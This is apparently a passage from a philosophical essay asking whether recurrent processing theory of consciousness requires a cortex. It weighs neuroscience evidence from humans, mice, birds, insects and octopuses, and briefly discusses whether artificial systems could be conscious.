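The narrowest version, which Lamme first held and later gave up, requires feedback to return all the way to V1. In *A new low*, the philosopher Benjamin Kozuch writes that, on this version, a simple visual content such as colour or motion is conscious if and only if recurrent loops between V1 and a higher visual area represent it. Seeing motion would then consist in an exchange between V1 and V5, and seeing colour in an exchange between V1 and V4.

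In 2001, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh carried out the best-known experiment in its favour. A magnetic pulse over V5 usually makes a person see a phosphene, a small moving streak of light. When a second pulse disturbed V1 about 25 milliseconds later, people did not see the phosphene. The first pulse had activated V5 directly rather than through V1, so the phosphene seems to have depended on what V5 sent back to V1.

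Blindsight also fits this version. Some people with damage to V1 can make accurate guesses about things in their blind area, although they say they see nothing there. Signals still reach V5 through pathways that bypass V1, which would explain the guesses. The blindness would arise because V5 can't exchange signals with the damaged part of V1. Kozuch adds that people who go blind usually keep having phosphenes or hallucinations only if the cause was something other than V1 damage.

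Yet some people see things without a working V1. Damage to V1 on one side of the brain blinds a person in the opposite half of the visual field, but some of these patients see an afterimage of a whole figure that extends into the blind half, if the rest of the figure falls where they can see. In GY, a man with blindsight, a pulse over V5 on the damaged side produced nothing, while pulses over V5 on both sides produced a moving phosphene in the blind half. People with Riddoch syndrome, who are also blind from V1 damage, can experience fast movement, which they describe as something moving that has no shape or colour.

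Kozuch concludes that V1 is usually necessary only because it is so effective at starting the right kind of loop. Without V1, V5 might exchange signals with V2, with V5 in the other hemisphere, or with the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye. He predicts that an extra pulse over V5 in the other hemisphere could bring back the phosphene in Pascual-Leone and Walsh's experiment. The evidence for these substitute loops is indirect, consisting mainly of dense connections between the areas and a rise in V2 activity when GY saw motion.

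The case against requiring V1 is based on human patients, so it doesn't depend on any wish to include insects. It also weakens the broader claim that the theory requires cortex, because if a loop between V5 and the thalamus can support an experience, one end of that loop lies outside the cortex.

### Loops anywhere in the cortex

A wider version accepts recurrence between any cortical areas that process the stimulus. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, a 2021 article by Brian Key, Oressia Zalucki and Deborah Brown, reviews the evidence that human experience depends on the cortex. Damage to V1 causes blindness, and damage to V4 impairs the experience of colour. By contrast, removing the superior colliculus, the visual centre of the midbrain, has only modest effects on the vision of rodents and primates.

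Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued in 2016 that insects may have experiences because parts of their brains do similar work to the vertebrate midbrain. They drew on Björn Merker, who notes that children born without most of their cortex still respond to some stimuli. Key and colleagues answer that these children often keep some cortical tissue, and that many such responses are reflexes that also occur in unconscious animals.

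The lesion evidence that conscious vision requires cortex is strong for humans but much weaker for animals that never had a cortex. Removing a person's lungs stops their breathing, yet a trout takes up oxygen without lungs. A lesion in V1 destroys tissue, the loops that run through it and the organisation those loops produce, so the patient's blindness does not show which of these losses caused it.

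Recurrence is also not sufficient for consciousness when it occurs in the cortex. Lamme concedes that some neurons keep interacting in deeply unconscious states, and they probably do so in the cortex. Matthias Michel and Adrien Doerig find a problem even in people who are awake, citing experiments with verniers, pairs of vertical lines in which the lower line is slightly to the left or right of the upper one. When two verniers with opposite offsets appear one after the other for 30 milliseconds each, people see a single vernier that is almost straight.

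Frank Scharnowski and colleagues applied a magnetic pulse over the back of the head at different times after the first vernier appeared. Pulses at 45 to 95 milliseconds made the combined figure look more like the second vernier, while later pulses, up to 370 milliseconds, made it look more like the first. Michel and Doerig infer that the visual cortex held the two verniers separately for over a third of a second. That is long enough for recurrence, but nobody saw either vernier on its own.

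Kozuch replies that the two signals suppress each other, so neither becomes a stable representation until they merge. The reply is reasonable, and the researchers who ran the experiment also favour it. But all of the cortical activity took place in the right location, so the reply relies on what that activity achieved.

### Block's background conditions and "meat machines"

Ned Block, who distinguished phenomenal from access consciousness, accepts that local recurrence can be enough for experience. But in a passage from his 2023 book *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, quoted by Closer To Truth, he writes that recurrent activity is sufficient only "given background conditions". These probably include intact connections with structures below the cortex. Kozuch makes the same assumption, giving brain stem activity as an example. Nobody has a complete list of these conditions, so it is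 hard to say whether an insect meets them.

Block's 2025 paper *Can only meat machines be conscious?* considers whether something biological belongs on that list. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post about the paper, Block distinguishes a computational role from the mechanism that realises it. For example, a pendulum and a quartz crystal are different realisers of the timekeeping role in a clock. Most theories of consciousness assume only the role matters. Block thinks they neglect the possibility that experience depends on the biological realisers.

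One candidate Block discusses for the crucial mechanism is the chemical synapse, where a neuron releases a transmitter that acts on the next cell. At an electrical synapse, current passes directly between the cells. Chemical synapses allow one neuron to inhibit another, but Block admits that some electrical synapses do this too. Learning in animal brains also requires chemical synapses. He does not claim to have found the mechanism, and concludes that if biology is essential, explaining why will take a breakthrough.

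Requiring chemical synapses would not exclude insects or octopuses. Fly photoreceptors signal with histamine, and octopus neurons use dopamine, glutamate and acetylcholine. The condition would exclude a simulation of a fly's optic lobe, which has no chemical synapses. Block suggests that computational theories tend to favour AI over simple animals such as insects, whereas biological theories may do the reverse. But the spinal cord and the retina are also full of chemical synapses, so a defender would have to add another condition.

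The main objection to Block's view is that it has no mechanism. SelfAwarePatterns also argues that any realiser plays its own causal role at a lower level. A transmitter matters to the next neuron because of what it does there, and an artificial part might do the same. On this account, the disagreement is about how much detail the description of the function should include. Block can reply that the description must eventually reach something non-computational, but he would still need to explain why experience depends on that level.

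### Feedback through NMDA receptors

The NMDA receptor is a more specific candidate, and Lamme lists it as a possible part of his theory. Glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter in the cortex, opens AMPA receptors by binding to them. It usually opens NMDA receptors only if the receiving neuron is already active, because a magnesium ion blocks the channel at rest. A signal that acts through NMDA receptors can therefore strengthen an existing response but is poor at starting one. This would suit feedback, which has to change a neuron's response to a stimulus without creating responses to things that aren't there.

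Matthew Self and colleagues, including Lamme, tested this idea in 2012 by applying small amounts of drugs to V1 while monkeys performed a figure-ground task. Blocking AMPA receptors mainly reduced the activity driven by the feedforward sweep, while blocking NMDA receptors reduced the later signal that distinguishes the figure from its background. The results link NMDA receptors to the signal on which Lamme built his theory, but the experiment did not test whether the monkeys stopped seeing the figure.

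*A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing*, the 2025 study mentioned earlier, tested memantine, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, in people. Memantine made the illusory Kanizsa triangle easier to decode from brain activity and left the signal for local contrast unchanged. This supports a special connection between the receptor and feedback, but the effect went in the opposite direction from the one in monkeys.

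Ketamine also blocks NMDA receptors, but Melanie Boly, who presented integrated information theory in the debate paper by Mudrik and colleagues, groups ketamine anaesthesia with dreaming sleep as a state in which people are conscious but unresponsive. A defender of the theory can answer that the drug leaves some receptors working, or that dreamlike experience differs from seeing a stimulus, but either answer makes the receptor a weaker test for consciousness.

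Requiring NMDA receptors would not exclude insects, because fruit flies have them. In 2005, Shouzhen Xia and colleagues reported that flies with less of one receptor subunit were worse at learning about smells. In 2012, Tomoyuki Miyashita and colleagues found that magnesium blocks the fly's receptors too, and that flies need this block to form long-term memories. The magnesium block is the property that makes the receptor attractive as a mechanism for feedback. These experiments concerned smell and memory, so they do not show that feedback in the optic lobe acts through the same receptors.

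Cephalopods probably also have NMDA receptors. In 2004, Anna Di Cosmo and colleagues used antibodies to find proteins resembling these receptors in the brains of cuttlefish and octopuses. However, Binyamin Hochner and colleagues had reported a year earlier that synapses in the octopus's vertical lobe can be strengthened long-term without NMDA receptors, so the receptors may not have the same functions there as in mammals. In mammals, they also contribute to pain signalling in the spinal cord. Because NMDA receptors are found in the spinal cord and in flies, requiring them for consciousness does not support the claim that consciousness requires a cortex.

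### Feedback onto the upper dendrites of layer 5 cells

The most detailed proposal concerns the shape of layer 5 pyramidal cells. *Beyond the feedforward model towards a richer understanding of visual perception* describes recordings from the different layers of V1 in macaques. Early activity reflected feedforward signals arriving in the middle layer, while later activity reflected feedback arriving in the layers above and below. Layer 5 pyramidal cells have their cell bodies below the middle layer and extend through most of the thickness of the cortex, so they can receive the two kinds of signal at opposite ends.

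Dendrites are the branches through which a neuron receives its input. The lower dendrites of a layer 5 cell, near the cell body, receive mostly feedforward signals. A long upper dendrite rises to the surface of the cortex and receives mostly feedback. If both ends are active at nearly the same time, the upper dendrite produces a large calcium signal, and the cell fires a rapid burst of spikes instead of one or two.

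Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki, Matthew Larkum and others developed dendritic integration theory from this mechanism. It is a separate theory from Lamme's. It holds that conscious processing depends on the coupling between the two ends of these cells, which input from the thalamus helps to control. A simplified formula shows the idea:

```
response = b · (1 + g·a)
```

Here b is the input near the cell body, a is the feedback at the upper dendrite, and g is the coupling between them. If b is 2, a is 1.5 and g is 1, the response is 5. If anaesthesia reduces g to 0, the response falls to 2, although the same feedback still reaches the cell. If b is 0, feedback alone produces no response.

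This could supply the ingredient that Lamme says his theory lacks. Recurrent signals that persist under anaesthesia would no longer count, because they reach the upper dendrites without affecting what the cells do. Mudrik and colleagues cite the theory as an example of the more detailed description of the brain that Dehaene called for in the debate.

Two experiments on mice provide its main support. In 2016, Naoya Takahashi and colleagues trained mice to report when something moved one of their whiskers, and measured calcium signals in the upper dendrites of layer 5 cells in the touch area of the cortex. The signals in some of these dendrites tracked the threshold at which the mice detected the movement. When the researchers altered the dendrites' activity, the threshold shifted, which showed that the dendrites influenced detection.

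Suzuki and Larkum tested the link with anaesthesia in 2020. They used light to activate the upper dendrites of layer 5 cells. This produced strong firing at the cell bodies in awake mice, whose cells also receive steady background input, but not in mice under any of three different anaesthetics. Blocking certain receptors for glutamate and acetylcholine also prevented the strong firing, as did silencing part of the thalamus. Because Suzuki and Larkum stimulated the dendrites directly, they could show that the signal was failing inside the cell. This is a clear advantage over Lamme's anaesthesia experiment, in which an absent figure-ground signal could have had many causes.

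Neither experiment shows that the coupling is sufficient for experience. A mouse that detects a whisker movement has acted on a signal, and Lamme would say that this is different from feeling it. In a later study, Takahashi and colleagues found that the relevant dendritic activity occurred mainly in layer 5 cells that send signals to regions below the cortex. The mechanism may therefore control which signals leave the cortex to guide behaviour, which is closer to access than to Lamme's "seeing". Detecting one whisker's movement also requires hardly any perceptual organisation.

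If the theory requires layer 5 pyramidal cells, it excludes every animal except mammals. Insect and octopus neurons have elaborate branches, but neither group has these cells. In their 2023 paper *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, Aru, Larkum and James Shine argue that large language models lack the features of the cortex and thalamus that researchers associate with consciousness in mammals. They add that these models do not sense the world through a body, and that living organisms, unlike programs, depend on their own actions to survive. These last two reasons do not concern the cortex and would not count against consciousness in a fly.

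### Design requirements that do not name the cortex

Key and colleagues accept that the cortex is necessary for human experience, but deny that experience in other animals has to depend on any particular brain region. They treat the cortex as a source of clues about which computations produce experience. On their view, an animal without the circuits to perform these computations would lack experience, just as the naked mole-rat, whose sensory neurons do not respond to acid, does not feel it.

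Their central claim is that a stimulus feels like something only if the brain is aware of its own processing of that stimulus. They think this awareness depends on forward models, circuits that predict the result of a process before it finishes. The models must form a hierarchy and predict the brain's sensory processing as well as events outside the brain.

This condition is stricter than Lamme's and comes close to a higher-order theory. Lamme holds that an organised representation of the apple is enough for consciousness, while Key and colleagues also require the brain to model what it is doing with that representation. Accepting their requirement therefore means rejecting the claim that local recurrence is enough, whether in cortex or elsewhere.

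Key and colleagues apply the requirement to pain and conclude that the fruit fly's brain lacks the necessary connections, so it and insects with similar nervous systems cannot feel pain. They say this supports but does not prove the null hypothesis that insects have no experiences, and they acknowledge that their model or the available anatomical data could be incomplete.

The caution is appropriate because their article appeared three years before Lin and colleagues found that nearly all the neurons in a fly's brain lie on closed loops. These loops make it harder to infer from anatomy that the fly has no forward models of its own processing, though they do not show that it has any. In 2015, Anmo Kim and colleagues recorded signals in the fly's motion-sensitive cells that anticipate the visual effects of its own turns, but predicting these effects is much simpler than modelling one's own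 perception.

An advantage of their approach is that its principles could still hold even if its conclusion about insects is wrong. If somebody found the required circuits in a fly, the same principles would count in favour of the fly having experience, whereas a rule that simply requires cortex would exclude the fly regardless of its circuits.

### Birds as a test

Birds lack the six-layered cortex of mammals, but many behave as though they see much as we do. *Conscious birds*, a 2025 review by Gianmarco Maldarelli and Onur Güntürkün, describes an experiment in which pigeons viewed flashing lights that can appear to move either sideways or up and down. The pigeons' responses alternated between the two directions while the display stayed the same, as people's perception does with an ambiguous figure.

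In another experiment, crows reported whether they had seen a faint stimulus they could detect about half the time. Some neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, or NCL, were active when a crow reported a stimulus and silent when it did not, whether or not a stimulus had appeared. The NCL has a similar function to the human prefrontal cortex. Under recurrent processing theory, this activity would count as "knowing" if it involved recurrence, but local recurrence in the visual areas could already be enough for "seeing".

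Maldarelli and Güntürkün argue that birds meet the theory's anatomical requirements, because they have recurrent connections throughout their visual areas and in the NCL. They are less definite about whether birds meet the physiological requirement. Other studies indicate that feedback changes neurons' activity during perceptual tasks, which suggests that birds do. But Maldarelli and Güntürkün conclude that the role of recurrence in bird consciousness will remain unproven until researchers manipulate it, for instance with optogenetics.

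A defender of the cortical reading could consistently exclude birds, but this would mean that a mouse sees consciously and a crow does not, solely because of how their brains are built. The defender could instead count structures that resemble cortex. Researchers used polarised light to map the direction of nerve fibres in bird brains and found layers and columns in the sensory areas, with a similar circuit repeated across them. The NCL has no such arrangement, so if its activity contributes to a crow's awareness, that contribution does not require layers.

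Layers and columns don't separate birds from invertebrates either. The fly's medulla has both, and the octopus's optic lobe has layers on the outside and columns further in. Maldarelli and Güntürkün explain the bird's layers by the needs of vision, and the same explanation works for an insect. Specialised circuits have to analyse every point of a two-dimensional image for edges, brightness and colour, and stacked sheets of neurons are an efficient way to arrange those circuits.

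The table shows what each version implies if one applies it strictly.

| What the version requires | Insects | Octopuses | Birds | Recurrent artificial networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feedback to V1** | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| **Loops between cortical areas** | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, unless cortex-like areas count | Excluded |
| **Perceptual loops plus background conditions** | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, but more likely than insects | Unclear |
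| **Chemical synapses as well as recurrence** | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded | Excluded on ordinary computers |
| **Feedback through NMDA receptors** | Receptors present, role in visual feedback unknown | Receptors probably present, role unknown | Receptors present, role in visual feedback unknown | Excluded |
| **Coupling in layer 5 pyramidal cells** | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
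| **Hierarchical forward models** | Excluded, according to Key and colleagues | Open | Open | Possible in principle |

Versions of the theory that firmly exclude insects by requiring a particular brain region or cell type also exclude birds, unless a defender relaxes the requirement. Versions that require a more widespread biological feature exclude neither insects nor birds.

### A function or a tissue

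A defender of the theory who wants to relax the cortex requirement in a principled way has to explain why the cortex matters. It could matter because of what it does or because of what it is made of.

If the function matters, the relevant operation in layer 5 cells would be the one in the formula above, in which feedback amplifies a response that the stimulus has already started. One line of code can perform the same operation, and other cells can perform similar ones. In 2022, Lukas Groschner and colleagues showed that the fly's T4 cells multiply two of their inputs. Both inputs carry signals forward from the eye, so this is not the interaction that the theory requires, but it shows that an insect neuron can do the arithmetic.

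The best defence of this option is to accept these consequences and treat the requirement as a hypothesis that researchers can test outside mammals. They could look for a cell in the fly's medulla that receives both feedforward and feedback signals, then check whether one amplifies the other and whether an anaesthetic uncouples them. The full function might also require much more than one cell can do, for example if many coupled cells have to organise a scene together. This approach fits Lamme's functionalism and his willingness to include insects.

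Anyone who thinks the function of layer 5 cells is sufficient for experience should also accept that a program performing that function would have experience. Dehaene accepts the equivalent consequence for his own theory. He told the debate that a phone would be conscious if its apps could exchange information flexibly in pursuit of a goal. If the layer 5 function is sufficient, the cortex is only where researchers first found it, and the theory no longer requires a cortex.

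The best starting point for defending the view that the tissue matters is Block's distinction between a computational role and its biological realiser. The two occur together in every being that we are confident is conscious, so the evidence does not favour the role. Science sometimes identifies a thing by its composition, and experience could turn out to be such a thing. Water, for example, is H2O, and a different liquid that looked and tasted the same would not be water.

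Anil Seth, who contributed a theory based on prediction to the debate paper, suggests a reason living matter might be special. In his view, the brain makes predictions to regulate the body and keep it alive, and our experience of the world and of ourselves arises from this process. An ordinary program has no body to keep alive. Seth calls the idea that only living systems can be conscious intriguing but not yet testable.

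David Chalmers popularized a thought experiment that shows why testing is so difficult. In it, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person would still say that they see red. A functionalist takes this as a reason to think the experience remains, since it would be strange for it to fade while the person insisted that nothing had changed. Someone who believes tissue matters can answer that the reports depend only on function, so they would stay the same even if the experience had gone. Asking the patient therefore could not settle the dispute.

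Even if tissue matters, the available reasons do not apply only to the cortex, since flies also regulate their bodies and have chemical synapses. Integrated information theory comes closer to justifying a preference for cortex. It holds that the grids of neurons at the back of the human cortex are well suited to rich experience, whereas the cerebellum is divided into many small modules. But integrated information theory is a rival of Lamme's theory, and Maldarelli and Güntürkün note that nobody has shown that such grids cause consciousness. The repeated columns of the fly's optic lobe also form a grid.

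A cortex can still be evidence of experience, because the more closely a brain resembles ours, the more likely it is to meet any conditions for experience that nobody has identified yet. Someone unsure which features matter can therefore be more confident about the mouse than about the crow, and about the crow than about the fly, without treating a cortex as necessary.
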